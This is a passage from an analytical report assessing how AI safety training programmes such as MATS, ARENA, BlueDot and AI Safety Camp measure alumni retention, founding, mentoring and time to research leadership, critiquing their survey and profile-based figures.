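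ARENA already has the hardest part of a good long-term study, a complete list of participants who all answered the first survey. If it contacted each cohort again after one, three and five years, it could report how many were leading research at each point. Some people would stop answering, but ARENA could use their first survey to check whether their backgrounds and original plans differed from those of the people who kept answering.

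### "Sped up by more than six months"

Programmes also want to know what difference they made. For each achievement, MATS alumni could say that it might not have happened without the programme, or that the programme had sped it up or improved its quality. On publications, 78 percent said that theirs "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened otherwise. Asked how much time MATS had saved, 14 percent said one to six months and 10 percent said more than six. Only 8 percent said that MATS had made the quality "much higher".

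A respondent who answers that MATS saved "more than six months" on a paper is guessing when the paper would have appeared if they had never gone to MATS. No record could show whether that guess is right, whereas an analyst can calculate how long the paper actually took from the dates when work began and when it was published.

Respondents sometimes struggled with the question. One person who reported organising two conferences ticked that the conferences probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, that MATS had sped them up by less than six months, and that it had sped them up by more than six months. These answers can't all be true, but they suggest that the person thought MATS had helped a lot, and most such answers should probably be understood the same way.

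It is also unclear which respondents these percentages cover. The 78 percent can't refer to all 72 respondents, because only 68 percent had published anything. If it refers to the 49 who had, then 38 people, or 53 percent of respondents, said they had a publication that might not have happened without MATS. MATS reports the time savings for a percentage "of alumni", without saying whether that means all respondents or only those who had published.

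Even if every answer were accurate, the survey wouldn't justify shortening a career forecast by six months. The question was about a publication, often a forum post, and finishing one six months sooner doesn't necessarily mean leading a team six months sooner. "More than six months" also has no upper limit, so an analyst can't calculate an average from it.

ARENA asks participants how long they would have needed to learn the material to the same standard alone. The averages were similar across the four cohorts, ranging from 9.3 to 10.8 weeks, but the estimate for the week on transformers and interpretability (the study of how models work internally) fell from 3.5 weeks in cohort 6.0 to 2.4 weeks in cohort 8.0, even though ARENA had added material to it. The cause is hard to determine because the estimates depend on the participants as well as the course. Later participants may have been quicker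 learners, since more of them had or were pursuing doctorates, or better AI tools may have made studying alone easier.

One participant told ARENA that the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do the work at all. If someone would never have finished the material alone, ARENA's effect on them can't be measured in weeks of study saved.

Programmes still have good reasons to ask participants what they would have done otherwise. In retention figures, a programme gets credit for everyone who stays, including people like the ARENA participants who already had jobs. Funders want to know what would have happened without the programme, and participants know more than anyone else about their own alternatives. Asking them also takes little effort, whereas a proper comparison would require following people who didn't take part.

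Some answers are also unflattering to the programmes. In the MATS survey, 8 percent of the alumni who answered a question about their progress through job interviews said that MATS hadn't contributed to it, and one described the whole experience as slightly negative. ARENA's latest participants thought that learning the material from the week on evaluating language models would have taken them only 1.3 weeks alone, compared with 3.3 weeks for the reinforcement learning week. Even if both estimates are too high, ARENA can still use the difference to tell which week adds more, as long as participants exaggerate both by about the same amount.

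Oversubscribed programmes could also test their effect more directly. ARENA accepted only a small fraction of the applicants for cohort 8.0, so some of the people it rejected must have been nearly as strong as those it accepted. If it followed both groups for several years and asked when each person first directed someone else's research, the difference in dates would be far better evidence of acceleration than anyone's estimate.

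## Careers reconstructed from public profiles

Analyses of public profiles can include people who never answer a survey. Three such analyses cover newcomers to AI safety. BlueDot Impact traced the people it had offered places on a 2022 reading course (headline figure 37 percent), Arb Research traced former participants in AI Safety Camp (5 to 10 percent), and Christopher Clay collected profiles from nine fellowships (about 80 percent). All three measure whether people entered the field or stayed in it, not whether they came to lead research.

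### From a list of names to a percentage

The analyst first needs a list of everyone whose career the study should cover. A training programme can use its own records, as BlueDot could because it had asked all its applicants for a CV or LinkedIn profile. Outsiders rarely have such a list, so for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* Clay used people who mention a fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who disliked their fellowship and went back to banking has little reason to mention it, and would be missing from the study if they didn't.

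The next step is to find each person online. This is easy with a link from an application form but much harder with only a name, which the person may share with hundreds of others or may have changed since. Some people also keep their work off the internet, so a programme that sends alumni into national security could appear to have lost them.

The analyst then records what each person is doing now. People tend to update a profile when they start a job rather than when they lose one, so someone whose contract ended in March may still appear to be employed in September. Some unemployed people also describe themselves as independent researchers while they look for work. Both habits make retention look higher than it is.

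Deciding whether a job counts as AI safety may be the hardest step. Ryan Kidd of MATS told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Its developers intended it as safety work, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. An analyst could reasonably put an engineer who works on it today in either category. BlueDot looked for signs that a person's work was motivated by AI safety, so it could classify two people with the same job differently if only one of them blogs about AI risk.

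Decisions about how to classify jobs can easily change the result by several points. Suppose 70 of 100 alumni work in AI safety. If an analyst correctly classifies 67 of them but also counts 10 of the other 30 because they have technical jobs at companies with well-known safety teams, the published figure will be 77 percent.

A useful check is to have a second person code the same profiles independently. The share of profiles on which the two agree can be misleading, though, because two people who each put 80 percent of profiles in AI safety at random would still agree 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Statisticians therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

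κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If the two coders agreed on 90 percent of profiles, and chance alone would produce 68 percent agreement, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Neither Clay nor BlueDot reports such a check.

Finally, the analyst has to decide how to count people who can't be found. Suppose a programme has 100 alumni and the analyst finds 60, of whom 48 work in AI safety. Leaving out the missing 40 gives a retention rate of 80 percent, while counting them as having left gives 48 percent. BlueDot divided by everyone it had offered a place, so anyone it couldn't trace counted as not working in AI safety. This tends to understate the share in the field. Clay's percentage leaves out everyone without a suitable profile, which tends to overstate it.

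### Who would have entered anyway

BlueDot studied the second round of its AI Safety Fundamentals course on alignment, which ran in 2022. It received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people. Judging by their application forms, 18 of the 342 (5 percent) were already working on AI safety. BlueDot later searched for each person's LinkedIn page, website and blog posts, and sent a survey in January 2024. It concluded that 123 were by then working roughly full-time on AI safety. BlueDot gives this as 37 percent, though 123 out of 342 is closer to 36.

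BlueDot counted 18 participants who were already working in the field at the start of its course and 123 who were working in it later, which it reports as 105 new entrants. The starting count makes this more informative than most alumni figures, because readers can see that the course wasn't responsible for the first 18. The subtraction is right only if all 18 stayed in the field, but the error is probably small. If four of them had left, there would be 109 new entrants.

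A bigger problem is that the 342 are people who received an offer, and BlueDot admits that in 2022 it had no reliable record of who attended the sessions or did the reading. If only 250 took part, and they included all 123, the share among participants would be 49 percent. But some of the 123 may have accepted a place and barely attended, and BlueDot shouldn't count those people as successes of the course. Everyone with an offer is the right denominator for a newcomer who wants to know what happens to people accepted on such a course.

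The course also took place just before interest in AI rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Kidd believes that public exposure to AI helped the safety field grow. Some of the 105 would surely have entered the field without BlueDot's help.

BlueDot tried to work out how many of the 105 were working in AI safety because of its course. In their applications, 20 of them had described plans for a different career or no career plans. After comparing these applications with what the 20 went on to do and with their survey answers, BlueDot judged that most of them wouldn't be working in AI safety without the course. In its conclusion, however, BlueDot credits the course with all 20, which is 6 percent of the 342. The other 85 already wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot claims only to have helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them.

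The 6 percent could be wrong in either direction. Many people who want to enter a field never do, so the course may have made the difference for some of the 85. Someone with no interest in AI safety in January 2022 could have become interested anyway a year later, after using ChatGPT.

Arb Research, a research consultancy, tracked 101 former AI Safety Camp participants itself because a survey alone would have favoured the successful ones. It estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers who wouldn't otherwise have joined the field. That is roughly 5 to 10 people in the sample, so reclassifying one of them would change the estimate by about a percentage point.

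Profiles are poor evidence of what someone would otherwise have done. A participant who had posted about alignment for a year before the camp looks likely to have entered the field anyway, while one with no such posts looks like a convert but may have been reading about alignment for just as long. The camp commissioned the assessment, and Arb disclosed a conflict of interest. That matters most for judgements like these, because readers can't check them against a record. Even so, a consultancy that only wanted to please its client would be unlikely to choose a figure as low as 5 to 10 percent.

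### Clay's 647 fellows

Clay studied programmes that take people much later in their training. He collected 647 profiles of current and former participants in nine fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job. Of these, 218 were from MATS participants, 118 from GovAI and 84 from ERA. The rest were from Pivotal, Talos Network, Apart Labs, PIBBS, Tarbell and IAPS. Some of these fellowships focus on governance, and Clay notes that Talos and Tarbell concentrate on placing people in jobs rather than on research. Many of the participants may therefore never have intended to lead research.

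Clay found that about 80 percent were working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. He extracted the data with AI tools and classified it using his own judgement, and he describes the result as directional. When a reader surprised by the high percentage asked how he had defined AI safety, Clay said he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He also estimated that about 4.5 percent, or around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside explicit safety teams. Deciding whether to count such people requires a written rule.

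Clay estimates that the 647 are only a third to a half of all alumni. About 518 of them work in AI safety. The share of all alumni in AI safety could therefore be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent if the 647 are half of the total, or from 27 to 93 percent if they are a third. If alumni without a suitable profile stayed in the field at half the rate of the others, a more moderate assumption, the share would be 53 to 60 percent. But people also leave a fellowship off LinkedIn for reasons other than leaving the field. They may value their privacy, or be far enough into their careers that a three-month fellowship in 2022 no longer seems worth listing.

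Clay's data also include people who were still in a fellowship. If there were 100 of them and he counted them all as working in AI safety, the rate among those who had finished would be about 76 percent.

His figures on further training are more reliable, because a profile either lists another fellowship or it doesn't. Seventy-two of the 647 (11.1 percent) did another fellowship afterwards. The share was 20.2 percent for ERA and 6.9 percent for MATS. Clay thought the overall figure showed some inefficiency. A commenter disagreed, arguing that some people may need six months of funding and mentorship, rather than three, to change careers.

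Repeat fellowships also affect any estimate of time to lead. At least 80 people (12.4 percent) had done a fellowship before the one Clay was studying, so counting from the later fellowship would date their entry too late. The true share is probably higher, because Clay believes people are much less likely to list less competitive programmes. Someone moving from one fellowship to the next may also count as retained in the field while still a trainee.

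### MATS's own 80 percent

When readers questioned Clay's 80 percent figure, he pointed out that MATS had reported a similar figure for its own alumni. MATS has worded its figure differently over time.

In a call for applications that closed in October 2025, MATS reported that 80 percent of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. In the call for summer 2026, MATS gave a total of 446 fellows and then reported that about 80 percent of alumni "now work directly" in the field, without specifying when they had graduated. Then, in January 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that 80 percent of those 446 had gone on to get "permanent jobs in AI safety". He added that some of them were independent researchers living on grants, which most people would not call a permanent job.

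The group grew a lot between the October call and the podcast. The summer 2025 round had 98 participants, and MATS had planned for 80 in the previous round, so only about 270 of the 446 had graduated before 2025. Eighty percent of 270 is about 215 people, while 80 percent of 446 is about 357. If MATS calculated the percentage only for the earlier graduates, Kidd's version adds about 140 people whose careers MATS hadn't counted.

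The podcast version is hard to believe if taken literally. MATS had announced that 75 of the 98 summer participants were continuing into a six-month extension, and most of them would still have been in it when the podcast came out. If none of the 75 had permanent jobs yet, the podcast's claim would require 357 of the other 371 fellows (96 percent) to have one. The October 2025 wording is the safest to quote. It also describes what people were doing at the time, whereas someone who has "gone on to get" a job may have left it since.

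None of the three statements explains how MATS arrived at 80 percent. One possible source is its alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, which had 123 respondents. MATS (2026) used this survey to analyse how it selects fellows, but the career results are inconsistent. The written summary gives the share of respondents working at AI safety organisations as 50 to more than 80 percent, while the accompanying table, which covers 106 of them, implies about 95 percent. For the latest round, the table lists 94 percent of respondents at an AI safety organisation and 100 percent at a frontier AI company, so either the categories overlap almost completely or someone coded them wrongly. MATS warns that the sample is skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

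A more likely source is MATS's tracing of individual alumni, which it described in 2024. Kidd also said on the podcast that he thought 98 percent of fellows were employed in some capacity, and MATS could know this only if it had information on nearly all of them. If tracing did reach nearly everyone, the 80 percent figure would ease the concern that the 2024 survey was skewed by who responded, since Richards reported a similar 78 percent among the 46 percent of alumni who answered. But "AI safety/security" is a broader category than the survey's "alignment/control", and the 80 percent figure, though plausible, can't be checked by outsiders because MATS doesn't say how it classified jobs or how many people it failed to find.

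Clay's result adds less support than it seems to. MATS fellows make up a third of his sample, and MATS probably used many of the same public pages, so outdated profiles would inflate both figures. The agreement also doesn't show that other fellowships do as well as MATS. If 90 percent of the MATS fellows in Clay's sample were in AI safety, only 75 percent of the other fellows would be.

### Safety jobs and capabilities jobs

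Some critics worry that safety programmes also supply people who make AI systems more powerful. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78 percent of respondents were doing alignment work and 1.4 percent were working on capabilities, a ratio of about 56 to 1. A later online comment, based on MATS's longitudinal career data, puts the ratio at 8 to 1 for alumni employed in these roles. The commenter refers to "our alumni", so presumably works or worked at MATS.

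The survey ratio depends on one person working on capabilities. Adding the two who replied late would reduce it to about 19 to 1. The 84 alumni who didn't answer in time could account for the rest of the difference. If 40 of them worked on alignment and 11 on capabilities, the ratio for all alumni would be 96 to 12, or 8 to 1.

The two ratios probably also cover different people. The survey covered only the first four rounds, while the career data may include later rounds and people who changed jobs after 2024. The comment is about employed people, so it may leave out some of the independent researchers who made up 29 percent of survey respondents. Without them, the survey ratio would be 35 to 1.

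The 8 to 1 ratio is probably closer to the truth for MATS alumni as a whole, although an online comment is weak evidence. Tracking can include people who no longer feel connected to the programme, and those working on capabilities are likely to be among them. If the ratio and the 80 percent figure describe the same alumni, about 10 percent of them work on capabilities.

### Why the results range from 5 to 80 percent

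The table compares the three profile studies and MATS's own figure, in its October 2025 wording.

| Source | Result | Selectivity | Denominator | What counts | Follow-up |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| Arb, on AI Safety Camp | 5–10% | By application | 101 tracked participants | Became a researcher and wouldn't have joined the field otherwise | Varies by edition |
| BlueDot | 37% | 342 offers for 450 applications | Everyone offered a place | Roughly full-time AI safety work | About two years |
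| Clay | about 80% | Competitive, but varies by fellowship | 647 people who list a fellowship on LinkedIn | AI safety work, judged by eye | From none to several years |
| MATS | 80% | Recently 4–7% of applicants | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | Working on AI safety or security | About nine months to three and a half years |

Arb's figure is lower than BlueDot's mainly because Arb left out participants who would probably have entered the field anyway. When BlueDot tried to do the same, it was left with at most 20 people, or 6 percent, which is within Arb's range. Arb also counted only researchers, while BlueDot counted any AI safety work. BlueDot's 37 percent and Arb's 5 to 10 percent therefore do not show that the reading course was several times as effective as the camp.

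The gap between BlueDot's 37 percent and the 80 percent for fellowships is harder to explain. If Clay's missing alumni stayed at half the rate of the others, which gives the 53 to 60 percent calculated earlier, missing people would explain about half of the gap. Counting everyone without a suitable profile as having left could explain all of it, because Clay's result would fall to between 27 and 40 percent. That would be too harsh, since BlueDot searched for each person by name, whereas Clay's missing alumni may be easy to find with a full list.

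Selection probably explains much of the rest. BlueDot offered places to 76 percent of its applicants. In a recent round, MATS accepted 4 or 5 percent of those who filled in its first form, or about 7 percent of those who then applied to specific mentors. About 15 percent of MATS fellows already have a PhD, and Kidd says that fellows with more research experience do much better on average. People who give up three months for full-time research have usually decided to try for a career in the field, while a reading course attracts people who are still making up their minds.

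The length of follow-up affects the figures for reading courses and fellowships differently. Few people have an AI safety job when a reading course ends, so the share working in the field rises as they finish further training and find work. Fellows are all doing AI safety work when their fellowship ends, so at first their share can only fall. Following everyone for longer would therefore tend to bring the figures closer together.

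The same person can also appear in more than one row. MATS drew its pilot participants from the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, and Clay found nine people who had moved between MATS and AI Safety Camp. A funder who added up every programme's successes would count some researchers two or three times.

### Finding leads among the profiles

Unlike the surveys by MATS and ARENA, a complete LinkedIn page usually gives a start date for each job. Clay suggests using his dataset to measure retention one, two and three years after a fellowship, and he offers access to people who explain what they want it for. An analyst could also search the same work histories for the first job in which someone directed other people's research.

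Since profiles rarely show who chose the research questions, the analyst should first find out how often they give the right answer. In an invented example, the analyst reads all 647 profiles and decides that 150 people look like research leads and 497 don't. The analyst then interviews 20 people chosen at random from the 150 and 40 from the 497. Twelve of the 20 turn out to be leads (60 percent), as do 4 of the 40 (10 percent). The estimated number of leads is

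150 × 0.60 + 497 × 0.10 ≈ 140.

This is close to the 150 who looked like leads, but only about 90 people are in both groups. About 60 of the 150 aren't leads, and about 50 leads have profiles that don't show it. Timing careers from profiles alone would give many people a date for an event that never happened, and would miss more than a third of the leads. The same interviews could fix this for the people in the sample if the analyst also asked when they first chose their own research question and when they first directed someone else's work.

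## Founding, mentoring and leading projects among alumni

In a call for applications that closed in October 2025, MATS reported that 10 percent of alumni who had graduated before 2025 had co-founded active start-ups in AI safety or security. That would be about 27 of roughly 270 people. Founders usually help decide what their organisation works on, so this figure comes closer to measuring leadership than retention does, but it isn't a count of research leads.

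### The 10 percent who founded organisations

MATS counts people rather than organisations, so 27 co-founders could have started far fewer than 27 start-ups. One person can also start several. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi co-founded PRISM Eval after MATS and is now founding a second company, but presumably counts once.

The word "active" seems to exclude organisations that have closed. If 40 of the 270 alumni had founded an organisation and 13 of those organisations had closed, MATS would still report 10 percent, although 15 percent had been founders. An analyst studying the timing of careers should include someone who directed a research organisation for a year before its money ran out, because that person did lead research. Leaving out closed organisations also favours recent ones, which have had less time to fail.

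The wording of this figure has varied, as it has for the 80 percent retention figure. In its call for summer 2026, MATS reported that around 10 percent of alumni had co-founded AI safety start-ups, without mentioning a graduation date or whether the start-ups were still active. Ryan Kidd kept the graduation date in his appeal to donors, but wrote that 10 percent had founded "AI safety orgs or teams", which could include someone who started a team inside an existing company. Either three different counts round to the same number, or MATS has described one count in three ways. The October 2025 wording is again the safest to quote.

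Few founders' titles show whether they lead research. Thomas Larsen, a MATS fellow in 2022 and 2023, left a research institute to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, and is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project. Two co-founders may also divide the work, with one directing research and the other raising money. If half of the 27 lead research, that would be about 5 percent of alumni leading research at organisations they founded. Alumni who lead teams at existing organisations would add to that figure.

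AI Safety Camp's published list of what its alumni went on to do includes at least 16 founders, among them founders of BlueDot Impact and the campaign group Stop AI. The camp had about 410 participants in its first nine editions, so the founders make up roughly 4 percent of them. However, the organisers list only the positions they know about.

A researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, commented on an AI Safety Camp funding appeal that several colleagues were camp alumni. An organiser realised that the camp's list had missed some of them, searched LinkedIn and found six alumni at Apollo, including its two co-founders. MATS also lists Apollo among the start-ups its alumni founded, so at least one founder appears in both programmes' figures.

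### Why founding can come early

People can found an organization without first being promoted or having led research. They need an idea, some money and usually a co-founder. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, has said that the company almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS, because founders need to know and trust each other. At MATS, Apollo's founders could watch each other work before committing to anything.

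Feuillade-Montixi came to MATS with no academic background. He then worked as a contractor for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and later co-founded PRISM Eval. Ariel Gil's AI Standards Lab began as an AI Safety Camp project, and he guesses that without the camp he would have started full-time work in the field at least a year later.

Funding can also start small. A camp project on policy proposals for high-risk AI first received $10,000, then three grants of between $184,000 and $200,000. The first grant shows that a funder was willing to take a small risk on the idea, and the later ones are better evidence that the project had become an organisation with staff to direct.

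MATS now has a separate track for founders and people who build the field in other ways, such as by running programmes. The share of alumni who become founders may therefore rise in the next few years, even if fellows don't become research leads any sooner.

### Timing the step from fellow to mentor

Programmes name their mentors and date their rounds, so an analyst can time the step from fellow to mentor without sending anyone a questionnaire. The method has five steps:

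1. List every fellow in a round, with the date the round began.
2. List the mentors of every later round, at other programmes as well as this one.
3. Match the names, using personal websites or LinkedIn to separate people who share a name.
4. For each match, subtract the first day as a fellow from the first day as a mentor.
5. Keep the fellows who never appear as mentors, and treat them as right-censored on the date of the last list.

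The last step is the easiest to forget, and skipping it would make the average time too short.

Jesse Hoogland, for example, was a MATS fellow in winter 2022–23 and became one of 16 new mentors about a year later, in winter 2023–24. Another of the new mentors was Jessica Rumbelow, whose company, Leap Labs, is one that MATS says it helped create.

AI Safety Camp has published similar lists. *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* links to summaries and contact details for the teams of the ninth edition, which had 159 participants. For the tenth edition, the camp named the members of each team, including 23 people on one project about interpreting models that predict numerical data. An analyst could check whether any of these people led projects in later editions.

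None of the major programmes, including MATS, AI Safety Camp and SPAR, appears to have published a count of former mentees who became mentors. SPAR is a part-time remote programme in which mentors supervise three-month projects. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, used an AI agent to search for past participants in all its programmes, checked the results by hand, and found about 80 in full-time roles at core AI safety organisations. It could search for former mentees among its mentors in much the same way.

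Kairos also estimates that its most promising participants, perhaps the top tenth of those in SPAR, now have a "time-to-impact" of 5 to 9 months, compared with 1 to 3 years when it started in 2024. Kairos bases this estimate on how quickly participants move into direct work, which can mean assisting someone else rather than leading a project. It attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency. Some people now drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs to enter the field, so they start sooner, but they don't necessarily need less training before they can lead.

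First mentoring is also a flawed stopping event because it can come very early in a career. SPAR accepts graduate students as mentors and requires them to supervise for only 2 to 10 hours a week. A doctoral student who proposes a project and directs three mentees for a term may meet the working definition of a research lead, but few employers would hire that student to run a team. Analysts should therefore report SPAR and MATS mentors separately.

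Mentoring can also come late because MATS turns away some people who want to mentor. For one round, MATS based the ratings that prospective mentors needed partly on how many fellows it wanted, so when someone gets their first mentee can depend on the size of the programme as well as on their ability.

Growth in the number of mentors could make former fellows appear to develop faster, because with more places to fill they could become mentors sooner while learning at the same rate. MATS had 23 mentors for 63 fellows in winter 2023–24, or one for every 2.7 fellows. By summer 2026 it had 100 for 120, or one for every 1.2. Comparing how long former fellows take to become mentors with how long they take to become team leads would help show whether this had happened.

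Mentoring can also lead people to take on more mentees later. One mentor in the winter 2023–24 round thought the experience had put them three to six months ahead as a mentor. They planned to take two or three interns the following summer, but without the experience they might have felt confident taking only one or two.

### What mentors thought 56 fellows could do

Halfway through the same round, MATS asked mentors which outcomes each fellow "could achieve in the next year if they wanted to". The mentors assessed 56 of the 63 fellows. They thought 43 (77 percent) could publish a first-author paper at a top conference, 23 (41 percent) could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company, and 9 (16 percent) could found a new AI safety research organisation.

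The mentors were judging what fellows could do, so a fellow who goes back to finish a doctorate doesn't prove the mentor wrong, and the 16 percent isn't directly comparable with the 10 percent of alumni who actually co-founded something. The mentors also had limited evidence. The programme had been running for about five weeks, and the median fellow reported two hours of contact a week, so a typical mentor had spent perhaps ten hours with the fellow.

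None of the three outcomes was leading a team at an existing organisation, which is probably a more common route to leadership than founding a new one. Mentors came closer to assessing this when they rated fellows from 1 to 10 on research taste, the ability to choose and correct a research direction. A score of 8 meant that someone could typically find and pursue fruitful directions independently, and a 10 meant that they could be a research team lead. The average was 7.2, so mentors thought the typical fellow was nearly ready to work independently but not ready to lead a team. The number of fellows who scored 10 would be more useful than the average for estimating the supply of leads.

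Mentors may find it hard to judge such abilities separately. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* examined later rounds, in which mentors rated fellows' domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. A single underlying score explained 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the ratings. The paper calls this a halo effect, in which a mentor impressed by one quality tends to rate the others highly too. Some of the overlap may reflect real ability, because good researchers are often good at several things. But it suggests that when mentors say a fellow could found an organisation, they may partly mean that the fellow is one of their best.

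MATS doesn't seem to have published a comparison between these forecasts and what the same 56 people did next. Its late 2024 follow-up of 18 fellows who had continued into the extension offers a rough check. If the forecasts held for this group and all 18 had tried, about three could have founded an organisation and about seven could have received an offer from a company's safety team. One had actually founded an organisation. MATS mentioned one who had joined a frontier AI company, but not to work on safety.

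The low number of founders is unsurprising, since few people want to start an organisation. The low number of fellows who took safety jobs at AI companies is stronger evidence against the forecasts, because almost all of the participants who had told MATS their plans hoped for a job at an existing organisation. However, fellows whom a company hired straight after the main programme had little reason to apply for the extension, so the 18 may have included unusually few of them.

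The forecast about papers looks more accurate. In the 2025 alumni survey by MATS, seven of the ten respondents who had last taken part in the winter 2023–24 round or its extension reported a paper at a top conference. That is close to the predicted 77 percent, but the survey results don't separate first authors from other authors, and respondents had had about a year and a half to publish rather than a year. If none of the other 53 fellows from that round had published such a paper, the true share would be 11 percent. MATS treats the survey as evidence of the most the programme might have achieved.

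At least one fellow from the round, Joseph Bloom, now leads a team. He is Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The mentors' form left out jobs like his, which are neither posts at AI companies nor new organisations.

A better test would be to contact all 56 people in 2029, five years after the forecasts, and compare the nine potential founders with the other 47. If four of the nine were leading research (44 percent) and only five of the 47 were (11 percent), mentors would have spotted something important about them within weeks. With such small groups, MATS would need to combine several rounds to be confident. The result would also matter for admissions, because MATS currently treats mentor ratings as the benchmark for choosing fellows. If those ratings predict good papers but not leadership, MATS could be getting better at selecting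 excellent contributors without easing the shortage of leads.

### Careers on the success pages

The MATS home page profiles 13 alumni, about 2 percent of the 631 people who have taken part. At least four of the 13 (31 percent) have founded or now run an organisation, about three times the rate MATS gives for its alumni as a whole. The profiles are still useful because six list the round the person attended, and some include what the person did beforehand.

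| Researcher | Began as a MATS fellow | Later step | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn | Winter 2022–23 | Co-founded Apollo Research in 2023 | Less than a year |
| Jesse Hoogland | Winter 2022–23 | Mentored at MATS in winter 2023–24 | About a year |
| Alex Cloud | Summer 2024 | Co-mentored at MATS in winter 2024–25 | About half a year |

Hobbhahn had already done a doctorate in machine learning and worked on alignment independently before he joined MATS. Measuring from his doctorate would add several years to his time to lead. His career is therefore better evidence of how quickly a trained researcher can start an organisation than of how quickly a beginner can become a trained researcher.

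Hoogland's case is stronger evidence of a fast rise within the field. As a fellow, he became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He helped organise two conferences on the subject, which led to a research agenda, and he now runs Timaeus, an organisation that pursues that agenda. By the time he became a MATS mentor, he probably met both parts of the working definition, because he had helped set an agenda and had fellows to direct.

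Cloud's half-year is the shortest of the three, and it comes from a list that his mentor, Alex Turner, uses to attract applicants. A team photograph on Turner's page shows four mentees in Cloud's round. Turner has mentored in many rounds, so one in four, the rate in the round that produced Cloud's story, may not be typical. Another former mentee on the list, Lisa Thiergart, took part in winter 2022–23 and later became a research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Without the date of her appointment, we can't tell how long that took.

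Dates are often missing even for alumni who went on to mentor or lead. Nina Panickssery was a fellow in summer 2023, joined Anthropic as a research scientist, and has since mentored several groups at SPAR and MATS, but her profile doesn't give the year she began. Johannes Treutlein was a fellow in summer 2022, started a doctorate, and has worked on alignment at Anthropic since 2024. His profile lists no team or mentees. He may well have some, but on this evidence his time from fellowship to leading is right-censored at four years.

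A programme with hundreds of alumni will have some fast careers to advertise even if leadership normally takes a very long time. Imagine 600 fellows who each have an 8 percent chance of becoming a mentor in any given year. After eight years, the share who still haven't mentored anyone is

0.92⁸ ≈ 0.51,

so the typical fellow needs more than eight years. But 48 of the 600 become mentors in their first year, enough to fill the MATS home page more than three times over. Every profile would be true, and a newcomer who read them all would expect to be a mentor within a year.

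Programmes have an understandable reason to concentrate on their best cases. A contributor to MATS's review after the summer 2023 round found it plausible that the top one to five fellows accounted for most of the programme's impact. If so, a funder may care more about whether MATS produces another fellow like Hobbhahn than about how the median fellow is doing. But a newcomer deciding whether to spend years training for leadership needs to know about the median fellow, and for that MATS would have to trace everyone in a round, including those without a notable success to report.

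## What surveys of researchers and employers say about experience

MATS could trace everyone in a round because it has a list of who took part. Nobody has a similar list of alignment researchers, so anyone surveying the whole field has to post a link on forums or email people they know, and can't tell how many researchers saw the invitation and ignored it.

A career survey can report a response rate only if it is sent to a fixed list of people. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, used such a list when it asked 47 people what they thought of its plans to invite research proposals. Thirty replied, a response rate of 64 percent, though the questions were about the funding plans rather than anyone's career.

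A survey of the field also misses people who have left. A former MATS fellow who now works in banking may still get an email from MATS, but is unlikely to see a forum post addressed to alignment researchers. Such a survey can therefore show how much experience current researchers have, but not how many of those who started in the field stayed long enough to gain that much.

### Years in the field

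The most useful survey for this purpose is AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers*. AE Studio, a company that works on approaches to alignment it considers neglected, ran the survey as an anonymous online form and gave $40 to an AI safety organisation for each researcher who completed it. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) analyses the answers.

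Two older surveys also included questions about respondents' backgrounds. Rethink Charity ran the 2019 EA Survey of people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many AI safety researchers come from this movement. AI Safety Support, an organisation for people who wanted to enter the field, ran the other survey in early 2021. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports some of that survey's results.

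| Survey | Respondents | Recruitment | Question about background | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE Studio, early 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers | Almost entirely through a post on LessWrong | How long they had been involved, and their current role | About 40% for two years or more; 18% leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation |
| EA Survey, 2019 | 1,206 on this question | Open to the effective altruism community | Areas in which they had at least three years of work experience or graduate study | 13 people (1%) chose technical AI safety |
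| AI Safety Support, early 2021 | 120 in industry or academia on one question | Shared as widely as possible online | "What best describes your current situation" | 89 in industry, 31 in academia |

None of the three organisations reports asking when anyone began to lead research.

The EA Survey question does not distinguish work from graduate study, so a doctoral student who had studied AI safety for three years would have ticked the same box as someone who had run a team for ten. Respondents could choose several areas, and 214 chose management. At most 13 people chose both management and technical AI safety. They might well be research leads, but some could have learned to manage in an unrelated job.

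The same survey shows how much the results depend on where respondents are recruited. Four percent of the LessWrong members who responded had three years' experience in technical AI safety, compared with 1 percent of all respondents.

AI Safety Support's question distinguishes industry from academia but not junior from senior people, because a professor and a first-year doctoral student would both answer "academia". One organiser used the timing of the answers to estimate that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Many of them were probably hoping to enter the field rather than working in it.

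*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* also divides respondents to a 2022 AI Impacts survey into those with more than about five years' experience and those with less, to compare their opinions about AI risk. The respondents were machine learning researchers in general, so we can learn little from their years of experience about careers in alignment.

### What AE Studio's 125 respondents can show

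AE Studio's 18 percent is about 22 people. Some of them may not be research leads, because someone can help lead an organisation by managing its money. The category also leaves out people who direct a research team at a company like Anthropic without running the company.

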